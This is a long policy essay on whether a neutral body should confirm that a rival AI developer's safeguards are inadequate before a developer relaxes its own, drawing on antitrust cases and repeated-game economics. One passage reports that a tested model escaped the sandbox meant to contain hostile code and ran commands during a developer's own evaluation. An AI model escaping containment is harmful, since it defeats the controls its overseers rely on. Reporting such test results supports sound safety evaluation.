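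An auditor that charges no fee can still depend on the developer for access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address the use of future access as leverage. A fund can replace an auditor's income, but only a law or a binding agreement can guarantee that B will let the same auditor back in after a bad report.

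### California's two laws

California has started to build some of the institutions that such a system would need. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" under the state's Government Operations Agency and sets requirements for their expertise, according to a press release on the California State Senate website. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

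OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them. Lehane (2026) wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally, with consistent rules for assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information.

The two laws could give A and B a list of auditors that neither had drawn up, and a private agreement could require them to use someone on it. But SB 813 is voluntary, so it doesn't force B to open its records, and its organizations assess compliance with state law rather than comparing developers.

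### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers could instead judge one another. They have the expertise, and they can learn from each other's tests. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said that no single research team could explore all the productive ideas for such evaluations, VentureBeat reported.

The obvious industry body to make the finding is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. It publishes technical work on testing and safeguards, and in March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

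The Forum expects members to show a commitment to safety when they join, but it appears never to have published a judgment that a member's safeguards were inadequate. It has a good reason not to, because companies share information about their own weaknesses expecting others to use it for defense. If B told the Forum in March about a way around its filters, and A used the report in May to argue that B's safeguards were inadequate, B would share much less afterwards and everyone would learn about new attacks more slowly.

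Industry bodies can judge their members under the right conditions. American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. It inspects plants, grades them and discusses the grades privately with the utilities' chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains this partly by the utilities' shared fear that an accident at one plant could ruin them all, which made them want badly run plants to improve.

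A relaxation trigger would weaken that motive. If the Forum found against one member, the others might be able to drop expensive safeguards, so they could gain from its failure. They might also protect one another, since any of them could be accused next. It would be hard to predict which motive would be stronger in a dispute between members. Outsiders would be in a worse position. The six companies above include no Chinese developer, so only competitors would judge a case against Moonshot AI, and they would not need to fear that Moonshot would later judge them.

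The Forum would be more useful for writing test methods than for deciding cases. In September OpenAI said it wanted to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories, starting with how they monitor their models. If the members agreed on how long a skilled attacker should need to defeat a safeguard, and how to measure that time, an outside auditor could apply the method to any of them. B would find it harder to object to a test it had helped write.

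### The antitrust difficulty

A joint finding by competitors also creates legal risks. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law contains a similar ban. Competitors may set safety standards together, but they risk breaking these laws if they use the standards to keep out a rival or to avoid competing with each other.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had refused its seal of approval to a gas burner after tests that were not objective. The association's members included competing manufacturers, and gas companies would not supply fuel to burners without the seal. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if proved, would support an antitrust claim. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. If the Forum found B's safeguards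 inadequate and these companies stopped offering B's model, B could bring a similar complaint.

Voting can cause the same problem when the body is open to outsiders. In 1980, producers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel producers were not immune from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

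If A only lowers its own safeguards after a finding, it doesn't exclude B from the market. The legal danger is that the companies lowering their safeguards may be coordinating. Safeguards are part of a product's quality, and competitors generally may not agree to make their products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. If A and two other developers vote that B met the trigger, and all three remove their identity checks the following week, a regulator could suspect that they had agreed on the removal as well as the finding.

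Developers already face a lawsuit over much looser contacts. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The allegation is unproven, and public statements alone may be weak evidence of an agreement. A signed procedure that barred developers from relaxing their safeguards until a joint body approved would clearly be an agreement. The developers would have to defend it as a reasonable safety measure, which seems possible but would be expensive to establish in court.

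Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* in November. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already seek such guidance by describing a plan to the Justice Department and requesting a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Such a letter would help a confirming body get started, but private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers could still sue.

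An independent auditor would reduce the risk because no competitor would vote on the finding, but the auditor could still be liable if it helped the developers coordinate. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organized meetings for two cartels of plastic-additive makers, supplied them with sales data and offered to mediate among the members. It argued that it couldn't have restricted competition in a market where it sold nothing. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2015 and upheld fines of €348,000 because the consultancy had knowingly contributed to the cartels' aims.

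An auditor that tests B's model and publishes the result is doing something very different from what AC-Treuhand did. It would move closer to AC-Treuhand's position if it privately told A and its competitors how far each of them planned to lower its safeguards, or suggested a date for them all to do so. The auditor should therefore report only on B, publish the result to everyone at once, and let each developer decide separately whether to change anything.

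## Does a second opinion prevent mistaken relaxations?

An independent auditor with good access to Developer B can still misjudge B's safeguards, and so can Developer A. A second opinion helps if the auditor catches A's mistakes without rejecting too many of A's correct findings.

### How two sets of errors combine

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose A's rivals make 1,000 releases and 50 of them cross A's relaxation trigger. A's own review catches 45 of the 50 (90%). It also wrongly flags 15% of the other 950, which adds about 143 false alarms, so only 24% of A's alarms are true. This can happen even if A's staff are careful, because they examine 19 releases that don't cross the trigger for every one that does. At that ratio, even a modest error rate can leave A with more false alarms than true ones.

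Suppose a second body investigates each alarm independently, and confirms 85% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. Suppose also that A relaxes its safeguards whenever it is allowed to.

| | A alone | A and an independent body | A and a body that relies on A's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified relaxations | 45 | 38 | 38 |
| Mistaken relaxations | 143 | 7 | 71 |
| Share of relaxations that are justified | 24% | 84% | 35% |
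| Missed violations | 10% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The independent body prevents about 20 mistaken relaxations for every justified one it blocks. Leaving aside any harm from waiting for its answer, the check is worth having unless blocking a justified relaxation does more than about 20 times as much harm as allowing a mistaken one.

That ratio depends heavily on how rare real violations are. If half of the 1,000 releases crossed the trigger, 86% of A's alarms would be true even without confirmation. The same body would then prevent 71 mistaken relaxations but block 68 justified ones, a much worse trade-off. Confirmation is therefore most useful when most rivals behave well.

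Once the body exists, A's staff may also start flagging anything that looks doubtful, because they expect the body to catch their mistakes. Suppose A then catches 98% of the real violations but wrongly flags 40% of the other releases. With the same body checking its alarms, A would make 19 mistaken relaxations instead of seven, and the body would have to investigate 429 alarms instead of 188. The body could discourage this by publishing how many of each developer's alarms it rejects.

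### When the body relies on the developer's evidence

The last column of the table describes a body that passes half of A's false alarms. This could easily happen if A sends it a file of test scores and press reports, and the body only checks whether the file supports A's conclusion. If A's testers ran B's model with the wrong settings, the body will read the same wrong scores. Suppose 47% of A's false alarms rest on a flaw of this kind, which nobody can detect from the file, and the body catches 95% of the rest. It will then pass about half of A's false alarms.

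Such a body blocks as many justified relaxations as the independent one but prevents only about half as many mistaken ones. It may also make A overconfident, because two separate groups will seem to have reached the same answer.

Evaluators can make the same errors even when they don't share a file, because they often use the same public benchmarks and attack methods. To reduce this risk, the body should run at least one important test that A did not run, and reach a provisional view before it reads A's verdict. It should also trace each piece of evidence to its origin, because three newspaper reports of the same leak count as only one source.

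### Price wars that nobody caused

So far the example has treated the rivals' behavior as fixed. But if B knows that its carelessness would let A relax, it may take more care, and mistakes in detecting carelessness then affect how B behaves. Economists study such problems with *repeated games*, in which the same players meet repeatedly and each keeps a burdensome promise because the others would otherwise stop keeping theirs.

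*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell from a low price alone whether another firm overproduced or demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose without the cartel for a fixed time, then restrict it again.

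A firm's expected profit over the whole future is then

δ/(1 − β) + (γ − δ)/(1 − β + (β − βᵀ)F)

γ is a firm's profit per period while the cartel holds, and δ is its profit per period in a price war. β is how much the firm values profit one period later compared with profit now. T is the number of periods from the price drop until cooperation resumes, and F is the chance in each normal period that the price falls below the trigger. Secretly producing more raises γ but also raises F. A firm keeps its promise if the added risk of a price war exactly offsets the extra profit from a little more output.

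In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it. Weak demand still sometimes sets off price wars. The firms fight them because if they ignored low prices, they could overproduce without risk and would start cheating. In one example, Green and Porter assume a 2.5% weekly chance of a price war that lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

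A developer could use this model to argue against confirmation, and the argument is sound if the threatened response is what keeps rivals careful. In that case, a body that cancelled the response whenever nobody had cheated would remove the reason not to cheat, so false alarms must be accepted for deterrence to work. But it is doubtful that OpenAI's clause keeps rivals careful, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a threat. If A relaxes, B loses some of the advantage it gained by skipping safeguards, but it is hard to believe that this prospect would make a careless company careful. If the clause deters very little, a mistaken relaxation adds risk and achieves nothing.

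### Acting alone or waiting for a third party

*Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park, 2009 working paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2011) compares two arrangements much like the ones at issue here. In the first, each side responds when it privately concludes that the other has cheated, and in the second, it waits for the judgment of a third party, the World Trade Organization (WTO).

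Two identical countries trade with each other in every period. Each would gain from raising barriers against the other's goods, but by less than the other would lose. Each can see the other's tariffs but not its concealed barriers, such as informal arrangements that favor local firms. It gets only a rough signal of those, such as smaller gains from trade than it expected, and bad luck can produce the same signal. Neither country knows what signal the other received.

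Under *private triggers*, each country decides in advance which signals it will treat as evidence of cheating. When it receives one, it openly imposes the tariff that benefits it most in the short run. The other country sees the tariff, and the two countries fight a tariff war for a fixed period before they cooperate again.

The difficulty is honesty. A country could start a war without a bad signal, or ignore a bad signal it did receive, and nobody would know. It will report truthfully only if it is equally well off either way. Starting a war brings a gain in the first period, before the other country can respond, and then losses for as long as the war lasts. The losses have to cancel the gain exactly, which fixes the length of the war:

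length of the war = gain from striking first ÷ (value of cooperation − value of a permanent tariff war)

The war's length is measured with discounting, so later periods count for less. Countries can't choose the length that would best support cooperation, because they would start wars for profit if wars were any shorter, and would overlook real violations to avoid a war if wars were longer.

Private triggers have other limits. In the cases Park analyzes, they restrain concealed barriers if the signals become more sensitive as the barriers grow. Even then, the countries do best by tolerating some cheating, because reacting to every faint sign would cause too many trade wars. Private triggers fail altogether if the other country can retaliate almost immediately, because neither country then gains by striking first, so neither will start a costly trade war. They also fail between a large country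 and a very small one, because the small country's tariffs are too weak to benefit it.

Park then gives the WTO exactly the same signals that the countries had. The WTO knows nothing more than they did, but it is neutral and has no reason to lie about what it sees. The countries no longer need a war of a particular length to keep each other honest, so they can pick any length they like. The best choice depends on how often a response occurs:

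- If responses are rare enough, the best response is short and one-sided. The injured country raises its tariff for one period, and the other doesn't retaliate. When countries value the next period half as much as the current one, "rare enough" means a chance below 25% per period.
- If responses are very common, above a level that lies between a third and a half, the best response is a permanent tariff war.

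In numerical examples, the third party brings large gains when the signals are fairly accurate and almost none when they are poor. At one level of noise the two arrangements are identical. In this model the third party can never do worse than the private arrangement, because the countries could always have it copy that arrangement. But Park assumes that the third party is neutral, costs nothing and causes no delay, and that the countries obey it. Without those assumptions it could do harm. In an earlier model by Hungerford, which Park cites, the WTO conducts costly investigations that reveal nothing, and it makes trade agreements harder to enforce.

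The honesty problem also applies to AI developers. A gains from relaxing its safeguards just as a country gains from striking first, so others have reason to doubt A when it says its evidence is strong. A neutral body can help even if it knows no more about B than A does. It could also authorize a smaller response, such as letting A drop identity checks on one product for 60 days, after which A would have to restore them or apply again. OpenAI's three conditions for relaxing safeguards don't include a time limit.

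The model is less reassuring about how often responses happen. The third party usually triggers them more often than the countries would on their own, because each response is short and cheap. In trade this is an improvement, since the countries cheat less as a result. A body that made relaxations smaller and more respectable might also make them more frequent, which would be good only if rivals became much more careful in return.

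The third party's finding is also public, so one mistake can affect every developer. Suppose five developers each have a 15% chance of a false alarm about the same harmless release, and their errors are independent. Without confirmation, the average number of mistaken relaxations is 0.75. Now suppose a third party examines the release if any developer raises an alarm, wrongly confirms 5% of such cases, and all five developers relax their safeguards when it does. The average falls to about 0.14, but the mistakes always happen five at a time. Attackers would then face weaker safeguards at all five developers at once, so a public finding should normally allow only the developer that applied for it to relax its safeguards.

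### Judges without police

A finding can also be useful to people who had no part in the dispute. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) studied how medieval merchants might have trusted strangers when no state could enforce their contracts. In their model, no two traders meet twice, so a trader who is cheated can't retaliate. Other traders could refuse to deal with the cheat, but they don't know what he did.

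A private judge solves this by keeping records. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If one trader then cheats, the victim can appeal, but only if he made this inquiry. The judge can award damages but has no police to collect them. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge can only record the refusal, after which nobody will trade honestly with him.

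For this to work, the damages must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable and an appeal worthwhile, but small enough that a cheat would rather pay them than lose future trade. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating is seven times as profitable as an honest deal, and an inquiry costs a third of an honest deal's profit. Honest trade survives in that example if traders value the next deal at least 90% as much as the current one.

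A confirming body could work similarly. If it published a finding that B's safeguards were inadequate, customers could avoid B, and B would have a reason to improve even if A kept its own safeguards in place. This would be a better way to discipline B than letting A relax its safeguards, because it wouldn't make A's model more dangerous.

The model assumes at first that the judge is honest and never makes a mistake. Milgrom and colleagues then consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid judgment. In the equilibrium they describe, a trader who pays once can expect demands forever, so traders refuse and take no business to the judge in that period, and he loses his fee and gains nothing. For this to work in the example above, traders have to value the next deal about 91% as much as the current one, only slightly more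 than the 90% required when the judge is honest.

Hiding a real violation is a harder problem. A trader with an unpaid judgment could bribe the judge to conceal it, then cheat his next partner and share the profit with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues call this the most difficult kind of dishonesty to deter and don't solve it. The equivalent here would be B paying the confirming body for a favorable finding, perhaps through a generous contract later. Both would gain from the deal and keep quiet about it. Random second checks, like those in Gujarat, protect against this better than the body's wish to keep its customers.

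The history behind the model is also in dispute. Milgrom and colleagues were partly inspired by the Champagne fairs, the center of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. The model's logic doesn't depend on the fairs, but they are poor evidence that private judges can enforce contracts without government backing.

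### How people punish when the evidence is doubtful

These models assume that people calculate well. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) tested what people do when they can punish each other on uncertain evidence. The experiment put 192 people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could contribute any number to a common pool. Each token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing a token returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, and a selfish player would contribute nothing.

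The players then saw a report of what each of the others had contributed. Depending on the group, the report was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and was otherwise a random number. In most groups, players could then spend up to ten extra tokens on punishment, and each token spent took three away from the target. Players in the other groups could not punish.

People punished more often as noise made the information worse, though more mildly each time. Many cooperative players were punished for things they had not done, while free-riders received punishments too mild to change their behavior much.

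| Accuracy of the information | Group earnings when players could punish |
|---|---|
| 90% | Much lower than with perfect information, and similar to groups that couldn't punish |
| 50% | Lower than in groups that couldn't punish |

Three people watched each contributor and each received a separate signal, which helps explain the result at 90% accuracy. At that accuracy, someone who put in all 20 tokens had a 27% chance that at least one observer saw a lower number. At 50% accuracy, the chance was 88%. Several developers watching the same rival could produce false alarms in the same way, even if each is right most of the time.

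Grechenig and colleagues conclude that where information is poor, high standards of proof are probably best, even if that means no punishment. Students in a laboratory are a weak guide to how large companies decide, because companies have lawyers and more time. But the students punished even though they had to pay to do it, whereas a developer saves money by relaxing its safeguards. In that respect, A has more reason to act on doubtful evidence than the students did.

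Later experiments compared punishment by players with punishment by a central authority, which is closer to a confirmation step. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) found no overall difference between the two when information was perfect or extremely noisy. With moderate noise, punishment between players escalated and was very wasteful, although it kept cooperation going for longer. Central control ended misdirected punishment but didn't increase cooperation. This suggests that a confirming body would mainly prevent mistaken relaxations and probably wouldn't make rivals more careful.

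People also care whom an authority punishes. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players could move between groups with different systems of punishment. The popularity of a central authority depended on how well players could observe each other and on whether cooperative players escaped punishment. Careful developers would presumably be reluctant to accept a body that had condemned one of them by mistake.

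An authority can also be too cautious. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (2010) describes an experiment in which the option to punish did not promote cooperation when punishment was unlikely to take effect. In the 1,000-release example, confirmation lowers the chance that a real violation leads to a relaxation from 90% to 76.5%, which should preserve most of any deterrent. If B could block nearly every finding by closing its records, any deterrent would largely disappear.

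### Where AI developers differ

Cartel members, trading countries and medieval merchants all expect to deal with each other for a long time. Green and Porter require a stable industry, so that firms know what to expect of each other. AI changes much faster. Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, which is far better at hacking, in about three months. A developer that thinks the next model will decide the race has little reason to protect its reputation afterwards. In the merchant example, if traders valued the next deal only 80% as much as the current one, their future trade would be worth less than half of what a cheat would have to pay, so cheats would refuse to pay and the system would collapse.

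The small number of developers causes a different problem. A medieval judge could lose an angry trader without much harm because he had many others. A confirming body might depend on five or six companies, some much larger than others, so the threat of losing one would influence it more.

The harm from a response also falls on different people than it does in a trade dispute or a price war. A tariff mainly hurts the country that faces it, and customers pay less during a price war. When A relaxes its safeguards, much of the added risk falls on the public, which has no say in the arrangement. If the developers design the confirmation step among themselves, they will probably accept more mistaken relaxations than the public would, because they save money on safeguards and bear only part of the risk.

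That risk can be permanent, whereas a country can lift a mistaken tariff. If A publishes a model's weights because of a false alarm, it can't get them back, and restoring its identity checks won't help people who have already been attacked. Suppose each mistaken relaxation in the 1,000-release example has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 13% if A acted alone, 7% with the body that relies on A's evidence, and 0.7% with the independent body.

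The body should therefore demand stronger proof for a relaxation that A can't reverse than for one it can. People may not do this unprompted. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe found that outsiders who decided whether to punish responded to the quality of the evidence, but not to the size of the harm or the penalty. So A's framework would need to set both standards of proof in advance.

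Nobody could learn the body's error rates from experience in time to use them, either. If rivals made 12 releases a year worth examining, it would take more than 80 years to reach 1,000. At the rate in the example, fewer than one release a year would be a real violation, and in many cases nobody would find out whether the body had been right.

Staged cases would be quicker. A developer could prepare 40 versions of its own system, weaken the safeguards on half of them, and ask the body to identify the inadequate ones. If the body wrongly judged one of the 20 sound versions inadequate, its estimated false-alarm rate would be 5%. With so few cases, though, the true rate could be as high as about 25%. At that rate, the body would confirm 36 of A's 143 false alarms instead of seven, and only about half of A's relaxations would be justified.

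## How fast could a body decide, and what does waiting cost?

A confirming body that rarely makes mistakes could still be too slow to be useful. Developer A has to keep its safeguards until the body answers, and by then Developer B may have replaced the model. Nobody has made a finding of this kind, but there are dates for some of the work it would involve.

| Assessment | Clock starts | Result | Time | Growth in AI task length over such a period |
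|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, by the British and American institutes | Unveiling, 17 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 6 days | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by the British institute | Release, mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 2 weeks | 9% |
| Astra, by OpenAI itself | First warning, 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days | 17% |
| An Anthropic risk report, by an outside reviewer | Receipt of the report | The date Anthropic asks for | 30 days | 21% |
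| DeepSeek V3.1, by the American institute | Release, 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 days | 29% |
| AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, by METR | Start of work, August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | More than 11 weeks | Over 60% |

The last column roughly shows how far the field moves in the meantime. It uses METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

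Special circumstances explain the two fastest results. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, so UK AISI and CAISI finished four days before the weights were due. They did this by running only the tests that worked on a hosted copy. AISI had a head start on GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI let it test a version before the release. An institute may also have other priorities. CAISI appears to have published nothing on Kimi K3.1 Pro by early December, six weeks after its release.

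Anthropic requests, but does not require, that reviewers finish within 30 days, and it states no consequence for missing the date. It may also send the report up to a week after its board receives it. METR published its reviews of parts of Anthropic's February and August reports about three months after each report, so 30 days would be quick.

### Why OpenAI needed 25 days

OpenAI had full access to Astra and good reason to hurry. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of V8 flaws that the institutes had used on K3. But OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser, escaped the sandbox meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer.

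An outside body would have to do similar work on B's model with less access, and B would have no reason to hurry.

OpenAI acted before it had the final answer, though. Once it couldn't rule out Critical capability, it paused work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. It makes sense to add protection on the basis of a suspicion, since a mistake would delay work by some weeks, but it makes much less sense to remove protection on the same basis.

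Judging the evidence can take much less time than collecting it. METR spent months inside Anthropic before publishing its assessment. The next day Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold for automated AI research. She works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text. Anthropic had been saying it might be about to meet the threshold, and four days after her post it said it had. A body that already had good evidence about B could probably rule within days.

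### What changes while the body works

The growth figures in the table depend on a pace that may not last. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025 and noted that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. At the older pace, task length would grow 8% in 25 days instead of 17%.

The growth is also in the capabilities of the best models, and B's model doesn't become more capable when a competitor releases a better one. Any finding that a particular version crosses A's capability threshold therefore stays true. Only a finding about safeguards needs to expire, since B can change its filters.

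B may also replace the model. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 14 weeks after K3, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. An inspection as long as METR's could therefore end just as B withdraws the version the body inspected. A would then have a correct finding about a model that is no longer available, unless B had published the weights.

Public evidence can be old before the body starts its work. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. Just before the next report, a reader could be relying on information that is seven months old. By METR's current estimate, the length of tasks AI models can complete nearly quadruples in that time. Anthropic reduces the problem by promising a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

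Testing also gets slower as models improve. Evaluators ideally measure how long a task takes a skilled person by paying someone to do it. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Public models can now complete some tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, so each new human measurement takes longer.

### Two models in which delay helps

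Receiving information less often can improve cooperation. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who see only imperfect evidence of each other's behavior. If they care enough about the future, they can cooperate better when the evidence accumulates for longer before they receive it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a partner gains 1 by shirking for a month. A bad result occurs in 10% of months when both partners work and in 30% when one shirks. If they see the result every month, the penalty for a bad one has to be 5 for each partner to offset the gain from shirking, because shirking makes a bad result 20 percentage points more likely and 20% of 5 is 1. Even when nobody shirks, each partner then loses an average of 0.5 a month to penalties, because bad results still occur by chance.

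Now suppose they see the results only every two months, and apply a penalty only if both months were bad. Both months are bad 1% of the time if the partners are honest, and 3% of the time if one of them shirks in one month. The penalty has to rise to 50 to deter shirking, but the average loss falls to 0.5 every two months, or 0.25 a month. If they wait three months, the penalty rises to 500 and the loss falls to about 0.17 a month.

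The partners must not see the first month's result early. If they saw that it was good, they would know that no penalty could follow, and they could shirk safely in the second month.

The method fails if the partners care too little about the future, because the largest available penalty is losing future cooperation. It also fails if the evidence is perfect, because honest partners are then never punished by mistake and faster reports only help.

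Even where the method works, it would be a poor way to decide when A may relax its safeguards. It makes penalties rarer but much harsher, and if the penalty for B's carelessness is that A drops its safeguards, a harsher penalty puts more of the public at risk. Pooling evidence is still worth borrowing from the method, because a body could then judge B's monitoring on three months of records instead of one bad week.

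*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011; final version 2014) deals with evidence that arrives late. One of its examples is two friends who live far apart and send each other gifts by post. If nothing arrives this week, the other friend may have sent nothing, or the parcel may still be on its way. Someone who reacts at once will sometimes punish a friend whose gift is only late.

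If the post never takes more than three weeks, the friends can divide their exchange into four separate games. The first covers weeks 1, 5, 9 and so on, the second covers weeks 2, 6, 10 and so on, and the other two follow the same pattern. In week 5 each friend reacts only to what happened in the first game, and by then the parcel from week 1 has arrived, with a postmark showing which week it was sent. Each game works as if there were no delay, except that its rounds are four weeks apart.

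Cooperation therefore takes more patience when the rounds are further apart. A friend who values next week 98% as much as this week values a round four weeks away 92% as much as one played now. For a friend who values next week at 95%, the figure is 81%. If cooperation requires at least 90%, the first friend can cooperate despite waiting for the post, but the second can't.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that waiting can also work when there is no limit on how late the evidence may be, as long as it rarely fails to arrive. A friend has little reason to send anything if the other will probably never learn what was sent. The proof for two players requires evidence that is almost perfectly accurate once it arrives. For larger groups with less accurate evidence, the players must be able to tell each other quickly what they have seen, and a player who has seen nothing must be able to assume that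 somebody else probably has.

A confirming body should therefore wait if it has good reason to expect more evidence. If it had been unsure about K3 on 23 July, it could sensibly have waited a few more days for the weights. But if B has refused to open its monitoring records, the evidence may never come, and waiting two more months would achieve nothing. The body should then decide on the evidence it has. Its test results should also state which version of B's model and filters it tested.

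### How long a wait is worth it

In the 1,000-release example, in which real violations were rare, only 24% of A's alarms were true. The independent body confirmed 85% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. To add the cost of delay, suppose that:

- a mistaken relaxation costs 100;
- each day of waiting on a true alarm costs 1, whatever the body eventually decides;
- never answering a true alarm costs another 200.

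If A acts on every alarm, 76% of its relaxations are mistaken, so the average loss is 76 per alarm. If the body answers instantly, the average loss falls to 11, with 3.8 from false alarms it confirms and 7.2 from true ones it rejects. Each day of waiting adds 0.24, because only 24% of the alarms are true. Waiting for the body is therefore better than letting A act alone if the body answers within about 270 days.

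| Share of A's alarms that are true | Cost per alarm if A acts alone | Cost per alarm with an instant body | Longest wait at which the body is still better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76 | 11 | About 270 days |
| 50% | 50 | 17.5 | 65 days |
| 75% | 25 | 23.75 | Less than 2 days |
| 90% | 10 | 27.5 | None |

If 90% of A's alarms are true, the body makes things worse even when it decides immediately, because it does more harm by rejecting true alarms than it avoids by preventing mistakes.

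However, the figure of 270 days overstates how long the body could take and still be worth having, because A could also ignore all its alarms. When only 24% of them are true, ignoring them all leads to a loss of 48 per alarm, which is less than the loss from acting on them all. Compared with ignoring every alarm, the body is worth having only if it decides within about 154 days. All the assessments in the first table took less time than that, although none covered everything a confirmation would require.

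The answer also depends on whose harm counts. If nine-tenths of the harm from a mistaken relaxation fell on the public and A ignored that share, A would count the harm as 10 instead of 100. By A's count, a body that decided instantly would then be barely better than no body. A should therefore not set the time limit itself.

### What does a developer lose by waiting?

While A waits, it keeps running safeguards it already has. It doesn't have to pause training or build anything new, so it loses only what it would have gained by relaxing them a few weeks earlier.

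Waiting for a finding would be less burdensome than OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 might suggest. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research, but much of that came from introducing the safeguards, which a developer would not have to do again while it waited. The continuing burdens include computation for monitoring and inconvenience to customers. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions.

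While a developer waits, some of the customers it has inconvenienced might switch to a rival, and they can do so quickly. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Such a shortage also limits how many customers a rival can take, at least until it publishes the model's weights and other companies can run the model too.

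Customers who leave may also be hard to win back. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report in November that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. It compared them with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and removing it then took years and billions of dollars. The comparison probably overstates the difficulty for many customers, since replacing a model in software is usually easier than replacing equipment on a radio mast. The committee also attributes the spread of Chinese models to their low cost, strong performance and ease of customization. If customers left A for a cheaper model, A wouldn't get them back by dropping its identity checks.

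A cost of 1 for each day of waiting, against 100 for a mistaken relaxation, doesn't seem obviously too low, but nobody has measured it. If each day cost 5, the limit of 154 days would fall to about 31. This would leave time for a quick test like the one on K3, but not for an inspection like METR's. A developer that asks for a fast answer should therefore have to show how much the safeguard costs it each week and how many customers have left because of it.

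### Do open weights make the decision more urgent?

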